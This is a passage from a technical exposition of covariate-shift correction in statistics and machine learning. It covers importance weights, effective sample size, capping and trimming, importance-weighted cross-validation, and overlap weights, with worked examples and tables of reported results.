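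Some practical guidance, cited by Colnet and colleagues, is instead to include as many covariates as possible, because missing one causes bias. That is a reasonable argument for including a variable that plausibly affects the outcome, especially if the source sample is too small to show the effect clearly, but a poor one for including record numbers, machine identifiers or the name of the hospital's software. Dockès and colleagues add that the variables behind selection are often much simpler than the predictor's inputs. For example, if a study of brain scans recruited mostly by age, the analyst may be able to compute the weights from age alone.

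### Many covariates and unbounded ratios

When the inputs are images or hundreds of measurements, picking covariates by hand is impractical. Jiao and colleagues instead use labelled source data to train a network R that reduces the p original covariates to d features. They then fit a domain classifier to those features, followed by the weighted predictor. In the version they analyse, each stage uses separate data.

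The features must be sufficient, which means that they retain everything the covariates reveal about the outcome:

Y is independent of X given R(X)

If that holds, the density ratio of the features equals the average of r(x) over all source cases with the same features. Averaging removes the variation in the weights that is unrelated to Y, which lowers the variance even if the true ratio is known. Estimation also becomes easier. With equally smooth functions and similar sample sizes n at the two later stages, the bound on excess risk improves from about n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness. For β = 2, halving the first bound takes 2⁵² times as much data with p = 100 covariates, while halving the second takes about 23 times as much with d = 5 features.

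Four variants were compared on two simulated datasets (Circle and Moon), three small medical datasets, and Office-Caltech, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object. The figures are percentages of target cases classified correctly.

| Dataset | Learned features, weights from features | Learned features, weights from original covariates | Learned features, no weights | Original covariates, weighted |
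|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weighting in the learned features gave the best result every time, beating the same approach without weights by 1.6 to 11.4 points. On Moon, weights from the original covariates did worse than no weights. These experiments flattened the weights by raising them to a power of at most 1, so they do not test the exact method in the theorems. The advantage also depended on training the network from scratch. When all methods started from a network pretrained on a large image collection, ordinary unweighted training reached 95.8%, 87.5% and 100% on three of the four Office-Caltech targets, against 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4% for the new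 method. The new method did better only on the fourth target.

Sufficiency is hard to verify. The network learns from source outcomes, so it may discard a feature that matters only for cases that are rare in the source but common in the target. The distribution of Y given R(X) can then differ between the populations even though the distribution of Y given X does not, which means the compression has created a conditional shift.

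A separate difficulty is that the density ratio may have no upper limit. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x, the ratio grows without bound as x approaches 0. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that most theory for the direct methods assumes a bounded ratio, and proposes to estimate a relative ratio first:

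φ(x) = r(x) / (α r(x) + 1 − α)

The ratio φ is the target density divided by the density of a mixture of the source and target populations, in which the target's share is α, so φ never exceeds 1/α. The analyst estimates φ, cuts off values too close to that limit, and converts the result to the target-to-source density ratio with r = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ).

The cut-off is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. With α = ½, a relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to r = 99 and one of 1.99 to r = 199. The method achieves nearly the best possible rate for the final regression, but it needs a lot of unlabelled data. In the least smooth case the theorems cover, the number of unlabelled rows must grow as the square of the number of labelled ones. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works at ordinary sample sizes.

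### Checks on the estimated weights

The simplest check is to record the average of the estimated weights over the source rows before dividing by it in step 7. This average should be about 1, as it is for the true density ratio. In the three-cell example, the overconfident classifier's weights average 7.6 and the underconfident classifier's average 0.7.

To check calibration, the analyst groups the out-of-fold scores of all rows, source and target, into bands and compares the average score in each band with the actual share of source rows. The lowest band matters most because it contains the largest weights. Cell C has 650 rows in the pooled table, 50 of them from the source. The overconfident classifier gives each of the 650 rows a score of 0.007, which implies only four or five source rows. A single calibration figure for the whole table could miss an error like this, particularly if few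 rows have low scores.

The analyst can check the estimated weights by measuring covariate balance. For each covariate, the analyst subtracts the target mean from the weighted source mean and divides by the standard deviation. A common rule of thumb is that the absolute value of the result should be below 0.1. Two populations can have the same average age but very different shares of old people, so the comparison should also include squares, important interactions and the shares in the tails. With entropy balancing, the means of the functions in Φ match by construction, so the useful comparisons are for functions left out of Φ.

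Good balance can still depend on very few observations. A simple check is the largest share of the total weight held by one observation, max w_i / Σ w_i. It is 1.2% in the three-cell example, and about 23% once the laboratory machine is included in the weights. No cut-off suits every problem, but if one observation has a tenth of the weight, the analyst should examine it and refit without it.

Nearly equal weights can also be misleading. *Beyond IPS* points out that such diagnostics are only as reliable as the classifier's probabilities and the covariates it receives. If the covariates omit whatever distinguishes the populations, the classifier cannot tell them apart, every weight is close to 1, and the recorded covariates balance perfectly. If both samples record a variable that was kept out of the classifier, comparing the populations on that variable can reveal the problem.

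## How weighting adds variance and how to limit it

Even exactly correct weights make an estimate less precise, because they make it depend mostly on fewer rows. In the three-cell example, the result depends heavily on the outcomes that the 50 people in cell C happened to have.

### Effective sample size

Suppose we average n independent losses, each with variance σ², using fixed weights w_i. The variance of the weighted average is

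Var(Σ w_i L_i / Σ w_i) = σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)²

A plain average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

This is the effective sample size. It equals n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single row has all the weight. Multiplying the weights by a constant does not change it.

When the weights are the density ratio, their average over the source rows approaches 1 and the average of their squares approaches E_S[r(X)²], the second moment of r. In large samples, then,

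n_eff ≈ n / E_S[r(X)²]

In the three-cell example, the second moment of the weights is 0.70 × 0.143² + 0.25 × 1.2² + 0.05 × 12² = 7.57, so 1,000 weighted rows have an effective sample size of about 132.

The derivation treats the weights as unrelated to the losses, but both depend on the covariates. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, give the exact variance of the weighted loss of a fixed predictor when r is known:

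(1/n) × (E_T[r(X) L²] − R_T²)

The variance for n labelled target rows has the same form without the factor r(X). Weighting therefore adds the most variance when the losses are large where r is large, and it can reduce the variance when the large losses occur where r is small. In the three-cell example, the weighted error rate has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, or 4.0 if the analyst divides the weights by their average. A sample of 132 target rows would give 3.8, so the effective sample size is a fair guide here.

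*To weight or not to weight*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, tests the formula for effective sample size, n_eff, on 99 million training points from Netflix. Shuffling the weights at random among the rows removes any benefit of matching the target but keeps the added variance. Training with shuffled weights gave almost the same test error as training without weights on a random subset of n_eff rows; the average difference was below 0.1%. Correctly assigned weights always gave lower error than shuffled ones. With an n_eff of 6.6 million, however, their error was still 1.035, compared with 0.947 for unweighted training on all the data.

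### Normal covariates

Suppose a covariate is normal with variance 1 in both populations, and its mean is 0 in the source and d in the target. Then r(x) = exp(dx − d²/2), and

E_S[r²] = exp(−d²) × E_S[exp(2dX)] = exp(−d²) × exp(2d²) = exp(d²)

The effective fraction, n_eff/n, is therefore exp(−d²). It is 78% when the means are half a standard deviation apart, 37% at d = 1 and 2% at d = 2. The fractions for independent covariates multiply, so with ten covariates whose means each differ by half a standard deviation, the effective fraction is 8%.

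At d = 3 the formula gives an effective size of 0.12 rows out of 1,000, although the effective size of an actual sample is never below 1. The largest of 1,000 source values is typically about 3.2, and about two fifths of the target population lies above that. The sample is missing the rows that would have had the largest weights, so its computed effective size is too high. An average weight well below 1, before any rescaling, is a sign that the sample is missing these rows.

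Differences in spread can be worse than differences in the mean. Let both means be 0, with variances σ_S² in the source and σ_T² in the target. The second moment is the integral of p_T²/p_S, which is proportional to

exp(−x² [1/σ_T² − 1/(2σ_S²)])

The second moment of the weights is finite only if σ_T² < 2σ_S². If v is the target variance divided by the source variance, the effective fraction is √(v(2 − v)), which is 87% at v = 1.5 and 44% at v = 1.9. Once v reaches 2, the second moment is infinite, and the effective fraction shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

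Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, illustrate this with a source standard deviation of 1 and a target standard deviation of 10. The weight on the most extreme of n source values then grows roughly as n^0.99, so collecting more data barely reduces its influence. They also trained classifiers on two-dimensional data. When the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, the weighted classifier still misclassified about half of target cases after 5,000 training rows. When the ratio was 0.75, which makes the weights' second moment finite, the classifier learned fairly quickly.

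### Why positivity does not bound the weights

Positivity holds in all these normal examples because a normal density is never zero, but e(x) can still come arbitrarily close to zero. With samples of equal size, e(x) = 1/(1 + r(x)). If the means differ by 1, e(x) is 0.08 at x = 3 and 0.01 at x = 5, and it keeps falling toward zero as x increases, so the inverse odds have no upper limit.

A stricter condition is that e(x) never falls below some constant ε. With equal sample sizes, r is then at most (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for ε = 0.05. If r is at most M, then E_S[r²] is also at most M, because it equals E_T[r], the average ratio in the target. The effective fraction is therefore at least 1/M.

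Weighting can work even when the ratio is unbounded. If the source is uniform on (0, 1) and the target has density −log x, the ratio is unbounded but its second moment under the source is 2, so the effective sample size is about half the actual one. The theory in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* requires the ratio to have a finite moment of some order above 2, which allows unbounded ratios like this one.

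### What learning bounds add

A learning bound limits how far a predictor's target risk can exceed its weighted training loss, even after the analyst has searched many predictors for a low loss. Cortes and colleagues assume known weights of at most M and losses between 0 and 1. For a finite class F, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R_T(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2MK/(3n) + √(2 E_S[r²] K/n), where K = log|F| + log(1/δ)

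Here R̂_w(f) is the weighted loss and |F| is the number of predictors. The largest possible weight appears only in the middle term, which shrinks as 1/n. The last term dominates in large samples and depends on the effective sample size, n/E_S[r²].

For one predictor in the three-cell example, with δ = 0.05, the bound allows the true error to be 24 points above the estimate. This is loose, since the estimate's standard deviation is under 5 points, so the bound is more useful for showing what the estimation error depends on than for setting a margin of error. Under mild conditions, a matching lower bound shows that estimation errors of about √((E_S[r²] − 1)/(4n)) can occur with some fixed probability, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on the weights' second moment.

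If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, Cortes and colleagues still prove a bound, but it shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4. They give no such bound when the second moment is infinite.

### Exponents, caps, trimming and regularisation

The usual remedies replace r(x) with less variable weights u(x). If losses are at most 1, this biases the estimated risk by at most E_S|r(X) − u(X)|, while the random error depends on the second moment of u. The table compares several choices of u on 1,000 rows of the three-cell example, where the true target error is 25%. All estimates use weights divided by their average.

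| Weights | Values in A, B and C | Effective sample size | Expected estimate of target error | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 13.5% | 1.1 |
| Density ratio | 0.14, 1.2, 12 | 132 | 25.0% | 4.0 |
| Square root of the ratio | 0.38, 1.1, 3.5 | 506 | 18.7% | 1.9 |
| Ratio capped at 5 | 0.14, 1.2, 5 | 260 | 22.3% | 2.8 |
| Cell C trimmed | 0.14, 1.2, 0 | 427 | 17.5% | 1.9 |

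The analyst can limit the variance by raising the ratio r to a power γ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives equal weights and 1 gives the full ratio. The weighted source then has a density between those of the two populations, proportional to p_S(x)^(1−γ) × p_T(x)^γ. For unit-variance normals with means 0 and d, this density is a normal with mean γd, and the effective fraction rises to exp(−γ²d²). At d = 2, taking the square root of r raises the fraction from 2% to 37%, but the analyst then fits the predictor for a population with a mean of 1 instead of 2.

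Zhang and colleagues work out what this does to a linear model fitted by least squares. In large samples, the coefficients vary around a centre θ*(γ) with covariance matrix

(1/n) × Σ⁻¹ (Σ_b + Σ_ε) Σ⁻¹

In this formula, Σ = E_S[r^γ hhᵀ], where h is the vector of terms in the model. The inner matrices Σ_b and Σ_ε are averages of r^(2γ) hhᵀ multiplied by the model's squared approximation error and by the noise variance, respectively. For a model that predicts one number for everyone, the noise part reduces to σ²/n_eff. If the model is correct, the centre is the true coefficient vector for every γ, so a smaller exponent adds no bias. If it is misspecified, a smaller exponent moves the centre away from the best fit for the target. In the three-cell example, where the average outcomes are 10, 20 and 40, the centre of the one-number model is 31 with full weights, 21 with square-root weights and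 14 with no weights.

A cap replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. Smaller weights don't change, so all the bias comes from cases that are much more common in the target than in the source. In the classification experiment of Cortes and colleagues, capping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect caps to help less when large weights reflect the true ratio than when estimation error causes them. A cap can also rise with the amount of data, as in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation*, so that its bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

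Cortes and colleagues had more success grouping the weights into quantiles and giving every row the average weight of its group. Using a single group makes all the weights equal, while putting each row in its own group keeps the full ratio. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, this method converged faster than ordinary importance weighting. Another option is a weight with a built-in upper limit, such as the overlap weight.

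**Trimming** drops the rows with extreme weights. In the example, removing everyone in cell C leaves an estimate that is exactly right for target patients under 70, but not for the target as a whole. Trimming is therefore defensible if the analyst excludes the same people from the target and reports the exclusion, but it is a poor choice if the predictor will still be used on them.

The analyst can also keep the full weights and regularise the fit with a stronger penalty on large coefficients, as Sugiyama and colleagues suggest. This stops a few heavily weighted rows from moving the coefficients far. It biases the fit towards a simpler predictor rather than towards the source population, and it does not change the effective sample size. Regularisation cannot help to estimate the error of a finished predictor, because the coefficients are already fixed.

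### Importance-weighted cross-validation

The best exponent or cap depends on the noise, the sample size and how wrong the model is, so the weights alone cannot determine it. Ordinary cross-validation estimates error in the source population, where equal weights tend to do well, and so it favours too little weighting. Sugiyama and colleagues correct this by weighting the validation errors:

1. Divide the source rows into k folds.
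2. For each candidate exponent γ, fit the model on all but one fold with weights r^γ.
3. Compute the errors on the remaining fold and weight them by r itself, with no exponent.
4. Repeat for every fold, average the results, and choose the γ with the lowest average.

Step 3 uses the full ratio because the aim is to estimate target error, regardless of how the model was trained. When each fold is a single row, the held-out row is independent of the model fitted without it, so the weighting identity applies. The average weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 rows. This holds for any loss and any learning method, but it requires the true density ratio.

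Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation as a way to choose the exponent by fitting a straight line to a curve. The source covariate was normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target covariate had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. This shift is so severe that full weights reduce 150 rows to an effective 10. Over 1,000 simulations, the average target error was 0.069 with the best exponent for each sample, 0.077 with the exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation, and 0.356 with the one chosen by ordinary cross-validation. Noise in the outcomes accounts for 0.0625 of each figure. The remaining error was roughly twice as large with weighted cross-validation as with the best exponent, and far larger with ordinary cross-validation. The differences were smaller in a classification problem, where the error rates were 9.0%, 10.8% and 13.2%, in the same order.

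Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be unreliable in a single sample even though it is unbiased. It applies the full weights to the validation errors, which also reduces the effective size of the validation data. The data therefore provide the least information for choosing the exponent in the cases that most need a smaller one.

The estimates can also be skewed. In the three-cell example, a validation set of 20 source rows has a 36% chance of containing nobody from cell C, and the estimate then reflects only people under 70. Kouw and Loog studied this skew using normal covariates with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target. Most estimates were below the true target risk, and a minority were far above it. In the smallest samples, twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it.

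The weighted error was then used to choose an adjustment to a model's coefficient. The best adjustment was 0.28. With two validation rows, the chosen adjustment was too high by about 1 in the low-estimate samples and too low by about 2 in the others. The difference between the two groups nearly vanished by 32 rows, but this was a mild, one-dimensional shift with an effective fraction of 63%, and a harsher shift would need more data.

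*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance with a control variate, a quantity that has a known average and tends to rise and fall with the estimate. The average weight can serve as one because it should be 1. If the weights in a sample average 1.2, the weighted error is probably too high, and the analyst can lower it to compensate. The paper reports that weighted cross-validation led to better settings with a control variate than without one. In the three-cell example, using the average weight as a control variate would reduce the standard deviation from 4.7 points to 4.0, about the same reduction as from dividing the weights by their average.

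### Averaging over exponents

Choosing one exponent from noisy estimates is risky when several look about equally good. Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead fit a linear model at each of several exponents, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and average the fitted coefficients. The shares given to the models are non-negative and add up to 1. A vector of shares s produces the predictor f_s, and the method chooses s to minimise

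(1/n_T) Σ [f_s(x_j) − f_1(x_j)]² + φ × C(s)

The sum is over the n_T unlabelled target rows, and f_1 is the fit with full importance weights. C(s) estimates how strongly noise in the source outcomes moves f_s and f_1 together, averaged over those rows.

The first term keeps the average close to the fully weighted fit, which is approximately unbiased for the target. Minimising this term alone would select that fit, despite its noise. The second term penalises the average for sharing that noise. With φ = 2, the two terms estimate the target error of f_s, up to a constant that does not affect the choice. Setting φ = log n, where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, penalises noise more heavily. Neither version needs target outcomes or a validation set.

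Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model is misspecified, the method is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its excess target error to that of the best average of the same fits approaches 1. The best average is at least as good as the fit with the best single exponent. If the model is correct, a penalty that grows with the sample size, such as log n, moves the shares towards the unweighted fit (exponent 0). The analyst therefore does not need to know in advance whether the model is correct. Both results require a bounded density ratio and a sufficiently accurate estimate of it.

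In the main simulations, a linear model with seven coefficients left out cubic and interaction terms. The unweighted fit did well when samples were small and outcomes were noisy. This makes sense because, at the milder of the two shifts, weighting 50 rows by the true ratio gives an effective sample size of about 7, or about one row per coefficient. Heavier weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. The averaging method with φ = log n stayed competitive throughout.

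The real-data test used American birth records, with 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. The models predicted birth weight in kilograms from covariates including the mother's characteristics and the length of the pregnancy. For each sample size, the researchers drew 1,000 datasets and measured how much each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same draw. The table gives the average excess in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

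| Source rows | Averaging, φ = log n | Exponent from weighted cross-validation | No weights | Full weights | Weights capped at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.031 | 1.100 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.421 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.347 |
| 150 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| 200 | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.097 |

Averaging did best at every sample size and full weighting did worst. Capping barely helped, while a single exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation beat both full weighting and no weighting. The differences are small in practice. Averaging improved on no weighting by at most 0.0009 squared kilograms, which is the squared error that an independent error of about 30 grams in each prediction would add. Averaging has so far been worked out only for squared error and linear models with a fixed number of terms, so someone weighting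 a classifier or a neural network would still have to choose an exponent by cross-validation.

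## Overlap weights

Unlike capping and trimming, overlap weights do not require the analyst to choose a cut-off. Each source row gets the weight 1 − e(x), the probability that a row with its covariates comes from the target, so no weight can exceed 1. The drawback is that the weighted source does not match the target exactly.

### Weights for comparing two groups

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, proposed overlap weights for a different problem, which is comparing outcomes between two groups whose covariates differ, such as treated and untreated patients. Both groups have recorded outcomes. Each person's weight is the probability of being in the other group, given their covariates.

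Their approach starts from the fact that an analyst can match both groups to any population that has the same kinds of people. Let p(x) be the density of the covariates in the pooled table, and let h(x) be a function that makes some covariates more common and others less. Weights of h(x)/e(x) in one group and h(x)/(1 − e(x)) in the other give both groups a density proportional to p(x)h(x). If we call the two groups source and target, several familiar weights are special cases:

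| Population that both groups match | h(x) | Weight on source rows | Weight on target rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and target pooled | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) |
| Source | e | 1 | e/(1 − e) |
| Target | 1 − e | (1 − e)/e | 1 |
| Overlap population | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e |

Matching to the target gives the inverse-odds weight, and matching to the source weights the source rows equally. Overlap weights use h = e(1 − e), which cancels the denominators e and 1 − e, so they stay below 1 even when e is close to 0.

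### Two meanings of the name

Some work on prediction uses the same name for a different weight. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues weight Flemish students by the inverse odds, (1 − e)/e, but call the results "overlap weights" in their discussion. The name is a natural one for a weight computed from an overlap score, but the two weights can differ greatly. Here they are for the three-cell example with 1,000 rows in each sample:

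| Cell | Overlap score e | Overlap weight 1 − e | Inverse-odds weight (1 − e)/e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (under 50) | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| B (50 to 69) | 0.455 | 0.545 | 1.2 |
| C (70 and over) | 0.077 | 0.923 | 12 |

A person in cell C counts about 7 times as much as a person in cell A under overlap weights, and 84 times as much under inverse-odds weights. The overlap weight is the inverse-odds weight multiplied by e, so the two nearly agree in A, where most rows come from the source, and differ by a factor of 13 in C. Readers can tell which weight a paper means from its formula, since only the inverse-odds weight has e in the denominator.

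Overlap weights are also much less sensitive to errors in the classifier. In cell C, the 0.03 error that raised the inverse-odds weight from 12 to about 20 raises the overlap weight only from 0.92 to 0.95.

### The overlap population

Multiplying the source density by the overlap weight gives the density of the weighted source. By Bayes's rule, 1 − e(x) = π p_T(x) / (π p_T(x) + (1 − π) p_S(x)), so this density is proportional to

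p_S(x) p_T(x) / (π p_T(x) + (1 − π) p_S(x))

This is the overlap population. Its density is low wherever either the source or the target density is low, and high only where both are high. In the three-cell example with equal samples, it looks like this:

| Population | A | B | C | Error rate of the fixed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 70% | 25% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Overlap | 32% | 51% | 17% | 18.5% |
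| Target | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25.0% |

Cell B makes up half of the overlap population because it is the only cell that is fairly common in both of the other populations. It is at most 30% of either, so the overlap population is not a blend of the two. People over 70 are 60% of the target but only 17% of the overlap population.

Overlap weights give a much more stable estimate than importance weights. The effective sample size is about 570 of 1,000 rows instead of 132, and the standard deviation of the estimated error rate is 1.8 percentage points instead of 4.0. The square root of the density ratio gave similar results, with an effective sample size of 506 and an estimate of 18.7%.

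Li and colleagues calculated the loss of precision for two normally distributed groups of equal size and variance. Overlap weights multiply the variance of the comparison by 1.26 when the means are one standard deviation apart and by 2.22 when they are two apart. By symmetry, each group keeps an effective 79% of its rows in the first case and 45% in the second, while importance weights keep an effective 37% and 2% of the source rows. Overlap weights are bounded, but the effective sample can still be small. When the means are four standard deviations apart, it is only about 7% of the rows, because hardly any source rows resemble the target.

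### Why more target data weakens the correction

Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes's rule by p_S(x) expresses the overlap weight in terms of the density ratio:

1 − e(x) = π r(x) / (π r(x) + 1 − π)

This is π times the relative density ratio from the discussion of unbounded ratios, r/(αr + 1 − α), with α = π. The relative ratio equals r at α = 0 and approaches 1 as α approaches 1. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues proposed it in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) for comparing distributions whose ordinary ratio may be unbounded.

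Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change a fit without a penalty, so training with overlap weights is the same as training with relative density ratios at α = π. Kimura and Hino list relative ratios as training weights for covariate shift, along with the full ratio and the ratio raised to a power. Relative ratios and powers of the ratio both introduce some bias but improve stability.

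The overlap weight depends on π, which is a problem because π describes the data the analyst happened to collect. The inverse odds also depend on π, but only through a constant that cancels. In the overlap weight, π changes the relative sizes of the weights, and so changes the population the weighted source represents. The table shows the three-cell example with 1,000 source rows and target samples of different sizes.

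| Target rows | Overlap weights in A, B and C | Weighted mix of A, B and C | Effective sample size | Estimated target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.003, 0.023, 0.19 | 11%, 33%, 55% | 152 | 24.4% |
| 200 | 0.028, 0.19, 0.71 | 19%, 47%, 34% | 305 | 21.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.125, 0.545, 0.923 | 32%, 51%, 17% | 570 | 18.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.59, 0.92, 0.99 | 59%, 33%, 7% | 950 | 14.8% |

The true target error is 25%. With few target rows, the overlap weights are close to importance weights. With 10,000 target rows, almost every row in the table comes from the target, so 1 − e is high in every cell and the weights are nearly equal. The analyst who gathers more unlabelled target data, which ought to help, ends up with less correction for covariate shift. (The table assumes a perfect classifier. In practice 20 target rows would be far too few to estimate e.)

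Li and colleagues describe the same behaviour in treatment comparisons, where the overlap population comes to resemble the smaller group when one group is much smaller than the other. This suits treatment comparisons because the small group limits the precision and the large group has plenty of people to match it. In prediction, however, the smaller group may be the source, and the overlap population would then resemble the source when the analyst is interested in the target.

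In the lung-cancer case, the source sample is about 137 times the size of the target sample, so the choice between the two weights would hardly matter. Even for a kind of person ten times as common in the target as in the source, the overlap weight is only 7% below the raw inverse odds.

The analyst can remove the dependence on sample size by rebalancing. One way is to give the two samples equal total weight when training the domain classifier. Another is to correct the scores afterwards with a formula from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. In the notation used here it is

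w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / [(1 − π)(1 − e(x)) + π e(x)]

which is proportional to r/(1 + r), whatever the sample sizes are. With 200 target rows, it gives weights of 0.15, 0.65 and 1.11, in the same proportions as 0.125, 0.545 and 0.923. Rebalancing makes the result reproducible, but α = ½ is still a convention. An analyst could choose any other value of α by computing r from the inverse odds and putting it into the relative ratio. Yamada and colleagues instead estimate the relative ratio directly by choosing a function g to minimise

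(α/2) E_T[g(X)²] + ((1 − α)/2) E_S[g(X)²] − E_T[g(X)]

At α = 0, this is least-squares importance fitting. The error bounds grow with the largest value of the ratio. A larger α lowers that value, so it also makes the ratio easier to estimate.

### Overlap weights as a gradual cap

Capping the density ratio at 1 gives a similar population. The weighted source density is then p_S(x) × min(r(x), 1), which equals

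min(p_S(x), p_T(x))

Cai and colleagues list this as an alternative to the overlap population. Li and colleagues also include it among their special cases, with h = min(e, 1 − e), and credit it to earlier work that designed it as a weighted version of pair matching. With equal source and target sample sizes, the weight on source rows equals r capped at 1.

The rebalanced overlap weight, r/(1 + r), is always between half of min(r, 1) and min(r, 1) itself. It is close to r when r is small, close to 1 when r is large, and ½ at r = 1. In the three-cell example, capping r at 1 gives weights of 0.14, 1 and 1, which produce a mix of 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%, an effective sample size of 509 and an estimated error of 18.8%. These results are similar to those from the overlap weight.

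Without rebalancing, the gradual cap is r = (1 − π)/π, the number of source rows for each target row. This explains the pattern in the table of sample sizes. With 200 target rows, the overlap weights behave roughly like weights capped at 5, which gave an estimate of 22.3% in the earlier comparison of capped and trimmed weights. With 10,000 target rows, the cap is 0.1, below the density ratio in all three cells.

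An exponent such as the square root pulls large ratios r down and small ones up. Both weights instead flatten the large ratios but leave the small ones almost in proportion, so source rows very unlike the target still count for very little.

### The minimum-variance theorem

Li and colleagues proved that overlap weights have the smallest variance of all the weights in their family. The proof depends on conditions that do not hold when a predictor is transported to a population without outcomes, so it is not a strong reason to prefer overlap weights in that setting.

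Suppose the analyst estimates the difference in mean outcome between the two groups after matching both to p(x)h(x). Let v_S(x) and v_T(x) be the variances of the outcome around its mean at x in each group. In large samples with n rows in total, noise in the outcomes gives the estimated difference a variance of

(1/n) × ∫ p(x) h(x)² [v_S(x)/e(x) + v_T(x)/(1 − e(x))] dx / (∫ p(x) h(x) dx)²

The variance is smallest when h(x) is inversely proportional to the bracketed term. If the noise has the same variance v everywhere, that term simplifies to v/(e(1 − e)). The best h is then e(1 − e), which gives the overlap weights.

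The bracket has two terms because both groups have outcomes. A row adds a lot of noise if e is near 0, where the first group has few people, or near 1, where the second group has few. Overlap weights reduce the emphasis on both extremes. When only the source has labels, the second term disappears because there is no estimate from target outcomes. The bracket becomes v/e, the best h is e, and the weight on a source row is h/e = 1. Equal weights therefore minimise the variance in this case, because the plain average is the most precise average of equally noisy observations.

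The equal-noise condition also fails for many losses. For example, 0–1 loss has variance m(1 − m), where m is the error rate, so in the three-cell example the variances in A, B and C are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.21. Minimising the noise term would then require weighting each row by one over its variance. The weighted mix would be 81% A, 16% B and 2% C, which is even further from the target than the unweighted source.

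Changing h also changes the population, and with it the true value being estimated. The theorem identifies the population whose value the data can estimate most precisely. If the goal is the error rate in a particular target population, any difference between that rate and the rate in the overlap-weighted population is bias. In the three-cell example, overlap weights with equal samples are off by 6.5 points on average. Their root-mean-square error is lower than that of importance weights only if there are fewer than about 300 source rows. With 1,000 rows, it is 6.8 points, against 4.0 for importance weights.

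### Exact balance

In treatment comparisons, if the analyst estimates e by ordinary logistic regression, overlap weights also make the weighted mean of every covariate in the regression exactly equal in the two groups, even in a small sample. Li and colleagues applied the weights to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart, and removed all differences in means across 72 covariates.

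The proof takes only a few lines. Let D be 1 for source rows and 0 for target rows, and let ê be the fitted score. Maximum likelihood sets the fitted total of each covariate equal to its observed total:

Σ x_i D_i = Σ x_i ê_i

Subtracting Σ x_i D_i ê_i from both sides gives

Σ x_i D_i (1 − ê_i) = Σ x_i (1 − D_i) ê_i

The left side is the covariate's weighted total over source rows, with weights 1 − ê, and the right side is its weighted total over target rows, with weights ê. The regression's intercept gives the same equation with x_i = 1, so the source and target weights have equal totals and the weighted means match too.

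Overlap weights balance the source and target only if both groups are weighted. In prediction, the target is the people who will receive predictions, and each counts once. If the cells in the example are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the mean cell number is 1.85 in both the overlap-weighted source and the overlap-weighted target, but 2.5 in the actual target. The difference between the weighted source and the actual target is almost one standard deviation, about ten times the usual limit of 0.1.

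A balance table can therefore be misleading if software weights both samples, because it will show zero difference for every covariate in the regression, however far the weighted source is from the unweighted target. The analyst should compare the weighted source with the unweighted target. Exact balance between the weighted samples also holds only when the regression is fitted by maximum likelihood without a penalty and the scores are for the same rows it was fitted on. A random forest, a penalised regression or out-of-fold scores will give only approximate balance. Entropy balancing is the appropriate tool for exact balance with the unweighted target.

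### Retargeting in treatment rules

Another argument for overlap weights is that the change they make to the population need not matter. Kallus (2019) makes this argument in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting* for treatment rules, which assign an action to each person based on covariates. The analyst tries to learn the rule with the best average outcome from past records of who received which action and what happened.

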